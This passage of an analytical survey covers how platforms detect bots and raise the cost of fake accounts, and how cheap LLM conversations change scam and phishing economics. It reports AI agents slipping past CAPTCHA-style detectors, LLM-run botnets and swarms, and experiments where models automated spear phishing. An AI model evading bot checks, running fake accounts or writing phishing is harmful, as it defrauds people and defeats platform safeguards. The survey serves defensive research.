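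Detection rates ranged from 33 to 87 percent. Proof of Human had the highest rate, followed by Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, which also analyze behavior. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile, which rely mainly on device and network traits, had the lowest rates. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that behavior reveals more than browser traits. But the rates combine all three kinds of bots, so they don't show how many of the AI agents each detector caught. In one example, ChatGPT's agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 while filling in the sign-up form, but Proof of Human flagged both its device and its behavior.

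hCaptcha's result is probably too flattering. It shows a puzzle when it suspects a bot, and Roundtable counted the bot as caught unless an AI agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try, but most of those that tried solved it easily.

The test's main limitation is that it included no people, so it couldn't show how often detectors mistake real visitors for bots. A detector that called every visitor a bot would have scored 100 percent. Roundtable acknowledges that it didn't measure false positives and that it used bots in their default configurations instead of adapting them to each detector, as a determined attacker would.

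### Looking for groups: SynchroTrap

A social network can observe an account for months, which gives it more evidence than a website gets from one visit. It can judge each account separately, for instance by training a classifier on the traits of known fakes or by checking whether an account has real friends. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) explain in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* that this approach misses many malicious accounts because classifiers overlook traits they haven't encountered, and friendships don't reliably expose hijacked accounts or well-maintained fakes. An LLM agent can maintain fakes that well with little human labor.

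Cao and colleagues therefore looked for accounts that acted together. Their system, SynchroTrap, ran at Facebook and Instagram and worked like this:

1. Separate the data by activity, such as liking pages, uploading photos or logging in, because an attacker may use a group of accounts for only one of these.
2. Record who performed each action, when, and with what "constraint". This is something that ties the attacker down, such as the IP address the action came from or the page a customer paid to promote.
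3. Count two accounts' actions as a match if they have the same constraint and happened within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
4. Calculate how similar the two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week. If they performed *a* and *b* actions, of which *m* matched, their similarity is **s = m / (a + b − m)**.
5. Link every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, and flag any connected group that is large enough.

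Suppose one account likes 10 pages in a week and another likes 12. If 8 of the likes match, the similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. If the accounts belong to strangers who happened to like one page at about the same time, the similarity is 1/21, or 0.05.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. About 730,000 had liked the same pages together, and 564,000 had logged in together from the same IP addresses. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99 percent of the accounts were malicious. Facebook then gave the accounts CAPTCHAs and undid their actions.

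SynchroTrap detected malicious accounts without analyzing the text they wrote. It worked because attackers rented a limited number of machines and had to deliver a certain number of likes to customers by a certain day. Attackers who write better text still face both constraints, which gives this method an advantage over text filters.

Attackers can still spread their actions over more time, addresses or targets. Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even if an attacker has unlimited accounts, because accounts working on the same target must avoid acting at the same times too often. They prove that the number of such accounts stays below the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the period. For a week of one-hour windows, however, that number has 50 digits, which is too large to constrain an attacker in practice. The true maximum may be much lower, but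 they describe finding it as an open problem. They argue more convincingly that spreading the actions out costs the attacker more and makes the customer wait longer.

### Botnets that write with language models

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write their posts. They found it because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals, which contained the phrase "AI language model". The discovery showed that LLM-run botnets existed, but searching for these refusals would miss a botnet whose operator removed them, which takes only a one-line filter.

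*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of agents that need less supervision could join communities and fake a consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these swarms from ordinary botnets because their members keep lasting identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to the responses they get, and pursue a common goal. These papers describe what swarms could do, but neither definition helps a platform recognize one from the outside.

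Some early evidence comes from Moltbook, a network where all the users are supposed to be AI agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked there for agents that secretly shared an operator. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7 percent) showed at least one sign of coordination. The paper found thousands of duplicated posts, 301 groups of numbered variants of the same name, and 1,183 agents that replied to themselves. Only 160 pairs of agents stood out for posting at the same times.

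A larger study of an agent platform, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), classified 66.1 percent of 174,458 agents as puppets. Nearly all of this came from two signals:

| Signal | Agents flagged |
|---|---|
| Three or more posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Nearly identical text | 80,960 |
| Unusually many posts | 410 |
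| More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Inspectors confirmed 94 percent of a sample of 200 flagged accounts. But very rapid posting mainly shows that an account is automated, which isn't an offense on a platform for AI agents. The only signal in the table that directly measures whether different agents act together flagged 27. Both studies mostly found operators who hadn't tried to hide, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how common hidden coordination is.

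### When every account writes differently

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested whether coordination can still be detected when an LLM words each account's posts differently. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added fake campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, so they knew which channels were coordinated. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and promoted an invented story, such as a rumor about a new humanitarian corridor, one to four times a day.

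Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaigns reworded their messages, spread them out over time or left out links. A detector that compared meanings did better. It represented the meaning of each English or Russian post as a list of numbers and looked for channels that published very similar posts within six hours. It found loud campaigns, even when half of the channels wrote in a different language, but missed quiet ones.

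So a campaign can hide its wording more easily than its message. To avoid the better detector, it has to repeat the message less often, which presumably also reduces its influence. This is a real drawback for a propagandist but may not affect a scammer who approaches victims one at a time in private and has no need to repeat anything in public.

Comparing meanings also produced false positives, which affected some political perspectives more than others. Channels that share a viewpoint naturally publish similar things during a war, and they react quickly. In the real data, a tenth of forwarded messages moved from one channel to another within about two minutes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not all coordination is manipulation. Group detection relies on the assumption, described in *Beyond Disinformation* (2026),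 that legitimate users behave somewhat differently from one another, but people in a political movement often behave alike.

Using AI to run every account may make the accounts similar in a new way. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used one language model, Qwen2.5, to simulate 100 of the real channels. The simulated channels tended to forward the same news. Of the messages they forwarded, 3.2 percent spread to four or more channels, compared with 1.1 percent for the real channels. A simple classifier could also distinguish their posts from real ones quite well. Qwen2.5 is an old model, and an operator can use several models at once, so these differences are probably another case of poor imitation.

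The similarity could even help attackers. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis hid campaigns inside the simulation, every detector failed because the other simulated channels were already about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. Posts on real social networks could also become more alike if enough honest people let the same few models write for them.

TeleTwin's detectors used only public messages. Telegram can also see which addresses and devices the channels' operators use, just as Facebook could in 2013, but outside researchers can't. That information is the best remaining evidence against a group whose members all write differently. It becomes less useful if the attacker can afford a separate connection and device for each account.

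### From "is this a bot?" to "whose bot is this?"

Everything so far assumes that a website wants to keep bots out, which was reasonable when a program filling in a login form was almost certainly malicious. Now a customer may be using the program to act on their behalf, and even a perfect bot detector would not help a shop decide which agents to serve. According to Fortune (2026), about a quarter of developers design the interfaces through which programs use their services mainly for AI agents, and over half of those developers worry about agents gaining access without permission.

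Google's Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA, lets website owners set different rules for different agents. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a verified shopping agent that may look up products and availability but faces stricter checks when it opens a customer account or starts a payment. For this to work, the agent must prove who runs it. The labels agents usually give themselves don't prove this, since any program can claim to be a well-known company's agent.

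Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard for such proof. It resembles DKIM, the signature system for email:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own web domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, it uses the secret key to sign parts of the request, including the name of the website and a time limit. This stops anyone who copies the signature from using it elsewhere or much later.
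3. The website fetches the public key from the company's domain and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with that company's key sent the request. As with DKIM, the sender may still be dishonest, so the website needs a reputation system to decide which signers to trust.

The signature also identifies the company that runs the agent, not the customer who instructs it. A scammer who subscribes to a reputable agent service sends requests with the same valid signature as the service's other customers. The website can complain to the service, which can close the scammer's account, but blocking the signature would block the honest customers too. Email providers have the same problem with spammers who use a reputable bulk mailing service.

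The larger gap is that signing is voluntary. When Wang and colleagues did their study, Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern didn't take part in Web Bot Auth, and companies that do can choose which requests to sign. A website can't reject all unsigned visits, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. An unsigned visitor could be a person, a legitimate agent whose maker hasn't adopted the standard, or an attacker's bot. The website has to go back to mouse movements and browser traits to tell them apart.

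Closing this gap would require ordinary browsers to also prove something about their users. Cloudflare is working with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify on a shared protocol for handling bot traffic without CAPTCHAs, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). The group plans to submit it for standardization. If such proofs become common, websites will have more reason to distrust visitors without one, including people who use an unusual browser.

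## Making fake accounts expensive

Providers can discourage bots without recognizing them by raising the price of a resource that every attacker consumes. The first serious plan put a price on every email, and it failed because honest senders would have had to pay too. Later defenses made accounts expensive instead, which affects spammers more because they may need thousands of accounts on a service where most people need only one or two.

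### A stamp on every email

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time on each email instead of paying money for it. The best-known system of this kind is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer joins the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number into a string, then calculates the string's hash, a value that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the hash doesn't start with enough zeros in binary, the computer changes the number and tries again. Each additional zero doubles the work, so finding a string whose hash starts with 20 zeros takes about a million attempts. The recipient's computer can check the string with a single calculation.

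The scheme needs to require enough computation per email to stop spammers, but so little that honest senders hardly notice. Laurie and Clayton looked for such an amount in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which would need an exemption. They then calculated how much the computation would have to slow down a spammer.

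If spammers bought their own computers, each machine would cost about $1 a day to run, and its owner might want to earn another $1 from it. Spammers were charging about 0.005 cents per message at the time, but Laurie and Clayton thought that advertisers with high profit margins would pay 0.1 cents if stamps made spam scarce. At that price, a machine could bring in $2 a day by sending 2,000 messages. Each stamp would have to take 43 seconds to compute to keep a machine from sending that many.

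Laurie and Clayton thought spammers were more likely to hijack other people's computers. If spammers controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each stamp would then have to take 346 seconds to compute.

These limits are higher than 60, but not by enough. Spammers who bought machines would choose fast ones, so a limit of 2,000 messages on their computers could mean only about 500 on an honest sender's old one. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. In one day, 0.62 percent had sent more than eight times the average of 60, and 1.56 percent more than four times. Under hourly limits, the stamps would have inconvenienced 5 to 13 percent of users, because many people switched on their computers and sent all their mail at once.

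Back objected that the calculation ignored a version of the scheme in which senders do proof of work only when they first write to someone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, conceded that this might change the numbers but said it would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter classifies as spam. That would spare most honest senders, but a well-written phishing email that passes the filter would also be exempt.

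An LLM doesn't make hashes any cheaper to compute, so the stamp would still cost an attacker something, but too little to deter targeted fraud. A machine that costs $1 a day and stamps 250 messages a day produces each stamp for 0.4 cents. The targeted fraud in an earlier illustration earned $1 per delivered message. A $1 stamp would occupy the same machine for a whole day.

Hearn, the former Gmail engineer, also disliked the idea of charging real money for email. He liked that a stranger in rural China could write to him for free, and pointed out that a charge treats all bulk mail as spam, including the notifications that Facebook's users want.

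### The price of a Gmail account

Gmail had to keep spammers from opening accounts in bulk and voting that their own mail was legitimate, but it couldn't charge its users. Hearn described the goal as "accounts that are free yet also cost money" for anyone who needs lots of them.

From about 2006 to 2010, Gmail's engineers built a spam filter for sign-ups. Hearn's contributions included a system that generated encrypted programs to run in the visitor's browser and detect automated sign-up scripts. The engineers could follow their progress through the prices on Russian account sellers' websites. The price of 1,000 Gmail accounts rose from about $25 when the work began to about $100. Hotmail accounts cost a tenth of that.

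Raising the price of fake accounts further was hard because sign-up filters sometimes flag honest people, who need a way to prove the filter wrong. All the large websites let them do this by sending a code to their phone. Phone numbers work well for this because nearly everyone has one and a second one costs money. But attackers can verify by phone too, so a fake account can't cost much more than a phone number. At 10 cents per account, spammers found it profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk.

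As with the CAPTCHA fee, the cost per message depends on how soon the provider closes the account. If a 10-cent account sends 100 messages, it adds a tenth of a cent per message, or $1,000 per million. Graham's figures implied that a million delivered spam messages earned about $90, so this price would have made ordinary spam heavily unprofitable. If Gmail closes the account after three messages, the cost rises to 3.3 cents per message.

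Scammers who earn $1 per message from targeted fraud could easily pay even that. To make this fraud unprofitable, Gmail would have to close each account after three messages and raise the price of an account above $3.

### Buying fake Twitter accounts

To study this market, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over about ten months, with Twitter's permission (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*). The median price was 4 cents per account, and merchants delivered 70 percent of the orders within a day.

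Twitter's barriers made fake accounts more expensive but didn't stop the merchants, who spread their registrations over tens of thousands of IP addresses in 164 countries. Ninety-two percent of registration attempts that triggered a CAPTCHA failed, so the merchants kept trying. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per 1,000 on average, compared with $30 for accounts without one. Hotmail addresses cost about $6 per 1,000, which suggests that the work of confirming them added more to the price than the addresses did.

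The merchants were careless about names. One sold accounts such as "Wendy Hunt", with the username WendyHunt5 and a random string of letters for an email address. Thomas and colleagues used such patterns, along with signs of automation during sign-up, to find several million fake accounts. Twitter disabled 95 percent of those the merchants had registered. Right afterward, 90 percent of newly bought accounts were suspended on arrival, but the merchants didn't noticeably raise their prices.

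The researchers expected the name patterns to work only on past registrations, because merchants could easily change them. An LLM can invent a different name, biography and writing style for every account, but not an internet address or a phone number.

### Phone numbers and their loopholes

Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought phone-verified Google accounts for a second study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. The first 2,217 accounts cost $85 to $500 per 1,000, and Google disabled 68 percent of them within a month.

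While researchers were tracking the market, the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent because merchants had found a way to get phone numbers almost for free. A free texting service gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, and merchants could have one solved for 0.07 cents. They could use that number to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service, and then use each of those to verify five Google accounts, for a total of 25 accounts per CAPTCHA. At the peak, accounts made this way were 60 to 80 percent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

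In January Google blocked the free numbers. It also limited other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. The price returned to its earlier level. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts and found that merchants had mostly stopped using the carrier behind the free numbers, whose share had fallen from 80 to 12 percent. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues recommend watching black-market prices, since a falling price can reveal a loophole the provider hasn't found yet.

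Their figures also show why the ceiling was so low. SIM cards cost 14 to 42 cents each in bulk, so at five accounts per number, the phone check added only about 3 to 8 cents to the cost of each account. Limiting every number to one account would have multiplied that by five, but it would also have blocked people from signing up if a previous owner of their number had already used it.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces COTSI, an index of what sellers charge to receive a verification code. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. The figures below cover the year to July 2025.

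| Country, average over platforms | Price per code | Platform, average over countries | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

SIM cards are expensive in Japan and Australia, and buyers there must show photo ID. But this does little to protect Japanese users of Instagram, because an attacker can register with a number from a cheaper country and other users won't see it. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number to other users, so an attacker who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. This is probably why prices of fake accounts on those two apps rose by 15 and 12 percent on average in the month before national elections, while prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no such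 pattern.

The listed prices can be misleading because some verification attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognize. If a seller charges for failures, a working code costs almost five times the listed price at a 21 percent success rate.

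Even so, the price of getting a fake account past a large platform is about the same as when Hearn wrote in 2014. One reason is that sellers can reuse each SIM card on hundreds of platforms. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports that police in Latvia seized 40,000 SIM cards in October 2025 from a network linked to more than 49 million accounts. That is over 1,200 accounts per card, though the network had probably used up many other cards before the raid. Some sellers don't need cards of their own. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* (2022) describes services that received verification codes on infected phones without their owners' knowledge.

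### Age and social ties

Platforms can also make an account earn its privileges over time. Hearn (2012), in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, said that Google examined young accounts more closely and treated them more harshly than established ones. Merchants responded by letting accounts age before selling them. The Twitter accounts that Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought had a median age of 31 days, and one merchant's were almost a year old. Twitter eventually caught only 8 percent of the accounts that stayed dormant.

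Aging an account by leaving it idle takes no intelligence. A platform can make this harder by counting only active time, such as months of posts that other people answered. Producing that activity used to require a person's attention for every account, but an LLM agent can now do it.

Account age still has some value as a defense, because even an agent needs a year to produce a one-year-old account. If the platform finds and closes a whole stockpile, the attacker has to wait or steal replacements. Stealing is a serious alternative because a hijacked account comes with its owner's history and friends, and *Consequences of Connectivity* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2014) identified 14 million victims of account hijacking on Twitter.

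Friends can vouch for an account in a way that its owner can't. *Re: Reliable Email* (Garriss, Kaminsky et al., 2006) proposed that mail from a friend, or from a friend's friend, skip the spam filter. In tests on real mail records, this could prevent up to 88 percent of an existing filter's false positives. Under this scheme, however, an attacker who gains one person's trust can also reach the inboxes of that person's friends.

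### SybilRank

Social networks used ties between users to find fake accounts as well. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, developed SybilRank for Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network. It works like this:

1. Choose some accounts that are known to be real and divide a fixed amount of "trust" among them.
2. In each round, have every account pass its trust to its friends in equal shares. The trust of account *v* after round *i* is **Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u)**, where the sum runs over *v*'s friends *u*, and deg(*u*) is the number of friends *u* has.
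3. Stop after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts, before the trust has spread evenly through the network.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends and rank the accounts. Staff then inspect those at the bottom.

Suppose a network has 1,000 real and 200 fake accounts, each with 20 friends, but only 10 friendships connect a fake account to a real one. If trust spreads evenly within each group, 0.05 percent of the real accounts' trust crosses to the fakes in each round. After ten rounds, the average fake account has about one fortieth as much trust as the average real one, so the fakes rank at the bottom.

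Now suppose that 10 of every fake account's 20 friends are real. Real and fake accounts then share 2,000 connections instead of 10, and a tenth of the real accounts' trust passes to the fake ones in each round. After ten rounds, fake and real accounts have practically the same amount of trust, so the ranking is useless for separating them.

At Tuenti, about 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, compared with only about 5 percent of the accounts that staff had been inspecting because users reported them. SybilRank didn't need to read anything the fakes wrote. Its designers assumed that attackers create and maintain fakes at low cost, and that such fakes are "unable to befriend many real users". The method therefore relied on both a structural advantage, Tuenti's view of the whole network, and an attacker limitation, the scarcity of links between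 fakes and real users.

The assumption was already doubtful before LLMs. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) found sellers who would connect a fake account with 1,000 users for $26 or less. The paper's system, also called Íntegro, first predicts which real users are likely to accept a stranger's friend request, based on traits such as their number of friends. It then lets less trust flow through those users' friendships. Of the 20,000 Tuenti accounts that each system ranked lowest, 95 percent were fake under Íntegro and 43 percent under SybilRank.

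Attackers don't control their victims' accounts, which is why Boshmaf and colleagues argued that Íntegro is hard to evade, but attackers do choose whom to approach. Íntegro predicts who will become a victim using data on people who accepted or rejected friend requests from earlier fakes. An AI agent that reads someone's posts, shares their hobby and talks with them for weeks may win over people who would have refused a crude fake, and those people don't resemble the earlier victims. Íntegro would then treat their friendships as fully trustworthy.

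Networks could count only stronger ties. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues suggested limiting the graph to ties between people who each place the other in a close circle. A real person's close friends are probably harder to imitate in large numbers, but someone in a romance scam may well treat the scammer as a close friend. This limit would also hurt new users, who have few ties. *Friend or Faux* (2020) points out that methods based on the social graph already work poorly on new accounts, because real and fake users don't look different until they have made a fair share of their connections.

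### Proving that someone is a person

An account's phone number, age and friends are all indirect evidence that it belongs to a separate person. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed proving it directly. An issuer such as a government would check, for instance in person, that someone exists and doesn't already have a credential, then give them one. The proposal relies on two things AI systems can't do: pass for a human offline and break modern cryptography.

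The credential is a secret that stays on the person's phone. When the person signs up for a website, the phone combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym, and proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that site, so the site can limit each person to one account and make bans last. The person gets a different pseudonym on every other site, and the issuer and the sites can't connect these pseudonyms even if they pool their records.

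This protects privacy better than a phone number does. Hearn noted that many countries require ID to buy a SIM card, so a government can identify a user through the number they verified.

The best-known system in use is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and the project issues a World ID if those irises haven't been registered before. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Governments could build personhood credentials on these wallets, but a wallet doesn't by itself limit anyone to one account per website.

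A personhood credential doesn't prove that a person is typing, because its owner can let an AI agent use it or rent it to someone else. Someone who earns about $2 a day solving CAPTCHAs might be willing to rent out a credential for $10. A broker could then use it on 200 websites, as sellers do with SIM cards, which would bring the price down to 5 cents per account, half of what a phone code costs. The credential's privacy protection helps the broker, because a site that bans the account can't warn the other 199.

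The broker would still need a different person for every account on the same site. An attacker who wanted 40,000 accounts on one social network would have to recruit 40,000 people or steal their credentials, and couldn't use the same person again to replace a banned account. Issuers can make renting harder by having credentials expire or by asking for a new face or iris scan from time to time. But each extra check inconveniences honest users, and malware on a phone could wait until the owner has passed it.

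Limits on the number of accounts matter less when an attacker needs only a few. A scammer can open one account with their own credential and have an agent use it to talk to thousands of people, unless the platform also limits how many strangers an account can contact. A BEC attacker who has hijacked a supplier's mailbox doesn't need a new account.

The privacy objections go beyond tracking. People whose iris data is stolen can't change their irises the way they would change a password. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered World's operators to stop collecting data there, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered them to delete the biometric data they had gathered in the country. Even a perfectly private credential could lead websites to demand proof of personhood where they used to accept anonymous visitors.

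Any such requirement also shuts some people out. Hearn acknowledged that phone checks were bad for people without phones and for users of Tor, which hides where a visitor connects from. People without identity papers, or who live far from an issuer's office, would have similar trouble getting personhood credentials, and they might lose access to many websites at once.

Finally, the issuer decides who counts as a person. A government could deny credentials to dissidents or issue thousands of false ones for its own propaganda accounts. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers so that no single one has this power. But then a person could get a credential from each, so a website that accepts ten issuers may have to allow ten accounts per person.

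## Scams that needed human labor

Fake accounts don't help a scammer much if he has no time to use them. Persuading one stranger to send money can take weeks of messages, and most strangers never send any. Scammers didn't have time to try this on people who were unlikely to pay, and that protected most people better than any filter did.

### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

In an advance-fee fraud, the scammer promises a fortune and asks for a payment to release it. In one online catalog of such emails, 51 percent placed the fortune in Nigeria and 34 percent in other West African countries, although many people already associated Nigeria with scams. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why people who lie about everything else don't lie about the location.

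Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes labor. Someone who replies, chats for a week and then backs out takes up the scammer's time and brings in no money. Herley calls such people the attacker's false positives. An absurd story keeps most of them from replying, so the scammer spends time mainly on the few who might send money.

Suppose a scammer can reach *N* people, and a share *q* of them would pay if pursued. Each of these brings in *G*, and pursuing anyone else wastes *C*. If the scammer pursues a share *a* of those who would pay and a share *b* of the others, the expected profit in Herley's model is

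**N × (q × a × G − (1 − q) × b × C)**

For example, suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would pay $2,000 each. An absurd opening draws replies from 40 of those 100 and from 500 people who would not pay, while a plausible one draws replies from 80 and 10,000. The scammer could also pursue all million people without waiting to see who replies. The table shows the profit from each approach at three costs per wasted conversation. All the figures are invented.

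| Cost of a wasted conversation | Absurd opening, 40 victims | Plausible opening, 80 victims | Pursue everyone, 100 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $70,000 | −$40,000 | −$19.8 million |
| 10 cents | $79,950 | $159,000 | $100,010 |
| 1 cent | $79,995 | $159,900 | $190,001 |

The plausible email finds twice as many victims, but it loses money when each conversation costs $20. It becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than about $8.40. At one cent per conversation, the scammer no longer needs an opening that puts people off.

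More generally, pursuing everyone is profitable when *q* is greater than C / (G + C). With $2,000 at stake, one person in 101 must be a potential victim if a conversation costs $20, but only one in about 20,000 if it costs 10 cents.

Herley inferred all this from the economics and didn't test different openings on real people. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* calls the argument circular. It also objects that victims aren't simply gullible, because scammers exploit particular biases that leave people confident despite warnings. That may well be right about the psychology, but Herley's calculation only requires that some people will pay, most won't, and the scammer can't easily tell them apart in advance.

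### The people who weren't worth the trouble

Scammers can also choose targets by what they know about them, such as their job or address. Herley considered how many potential victims would then be worth pursuing. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would pay, or 2,000 in a population of 200 million, and that each victim brings in 100 times what a wasted attempt costs. Suppose also that the scammer, comparing a random potential victim with a random other person, picks the right one 95 percent of the time. The most profitable strategy reaches only 3.5 percent of the potential victims, or about 70, because finding the other 1,930 would take too many wasted conversations. (Herley's text gives 80 and attributes it to a less accurate scammer, which doesn't fit the paper's own curves.)

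If a conversation costs a hundredth as much, the scammer's best strategy in the same model reaches about 1,140 of the 2,000, but it involves approaching about 3.1 million people instead of 3,700. Many more people then have to deal with a scam, even if they don't fall for it.

Cheap conversations also reduce the scammer's risk. In Herley's example, an attacker who has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, and at least one success is practically certain. The attacker also learns from those attempts what kind of person pays. Herley thought this was nearly impossible to learn when victims are rare.

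Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's point to LLMs. They argued that scammers already got enough replies but lacked the labor to turn them into payments. With an LLM, one person could run thousands of conversations at once, and could use subtler stories that fool many more people than the Nigerian fortune did. Even an LLM's tendency to confidently make things up would be useful to a scammer. They thought the many students testing whether ChatGPT could write a more persuasive phishing email were missing the main risk.

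Herley also suggested flooding scammers with fake victims who reply but never pay. In the example above, 3,500 fake victims would wipe out the $70,000 profit if each conversation costs the scammer $20. At 10 cents per conversation, wiping out the profit from the plausible email would take 1.59 million fake victims. Defenders can also lower their own costs by having LLMs play the fake victims, but these conversations hurt a scammer less when a program handles them instead of a person.

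### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers have mostly studied the first step, whether an email gets someone to click a link. In 2023 AI was still worse at this than experts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) sent emails to 112 people. GPT-4's emails got clicks from 30 to 44 percent of recipients, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote following rules for seeming credible and relevant.

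A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. For the AI groups, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each target and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email.

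Twelve percent of recipients clicked a link in ordinary phishing emails, compared with 54 percent for both emails written by human experts and emails fully automated with AI. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate rose only to 56 percent. Researching one target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while automating both steps cost about 4 cents.

Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changed its rate by four percentage points. The experts sent their whole group the same invitation to become research assistants, which worked because nearly everyone was a student or researcher. The experiment therefore showed that personalized AI emails could match one well-chosen group email, but it didn't compare them with emails from an expert who had studied each target.

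*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* compared phishing emails personalized by language models with emails personalized by hand. Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's security training. Small open models, running on the researchers' own hardware, searched the web for each person's email address, summarized the results, and wrote an invitation, for example to a conference or a collaboration. For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior researcher did the same work by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

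| Email | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) |
| Personalized by LLMs | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Personalized by a person | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |

The LLM-personalized emails had about two and a half times the click rate of generic phishing. The paper divides by the number of emails sent, which puts their rate at 10.0 percent, almost three times that of generic phishing. A person with seven minutes still got more than twice the click rate of the LLMs.

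The comparison with generic phishing probably exaggerates the benefit of personalization, because only people with some public information online could get a personalized email, and most who got generic ones had none. A few hundred people with public information were also sent generic emails. The LLM's generic email got clicks from 5.6 to 7.6 percent of them, depending on how much information was available, compared with 3.2 percent of people without any. Personalization may therefore have raised clicks by only about half among similar recipients. These control groups were small, with about 100 people for each level of information.

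Other features of the study probably made the click rates too low. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, notes that the models were simple and that the participants had received security training and knew a test was coming. Current models are far more capable, and the human result shows that better emails were possible with the same information.

An attacker who writes from inside an organization may not need details about each target. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on about 9,000 staff at a university. The emails seemed to come from within the university, and those written by LLMs did as well as those written by communications professionals, including when they appeared to come from a supervisor's hijacked account.

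### What personal details add

An attacker can easily find usable details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) collected public posts from 200 Instagram users and found that the first 10 to 15 contained most of what an LLM could use. The emails the LLM wrote typically included only one or two real details about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and it made up most of the other names and places. The researchers didn't send these emails to the users, so the study can't show how many would have fallen for them.

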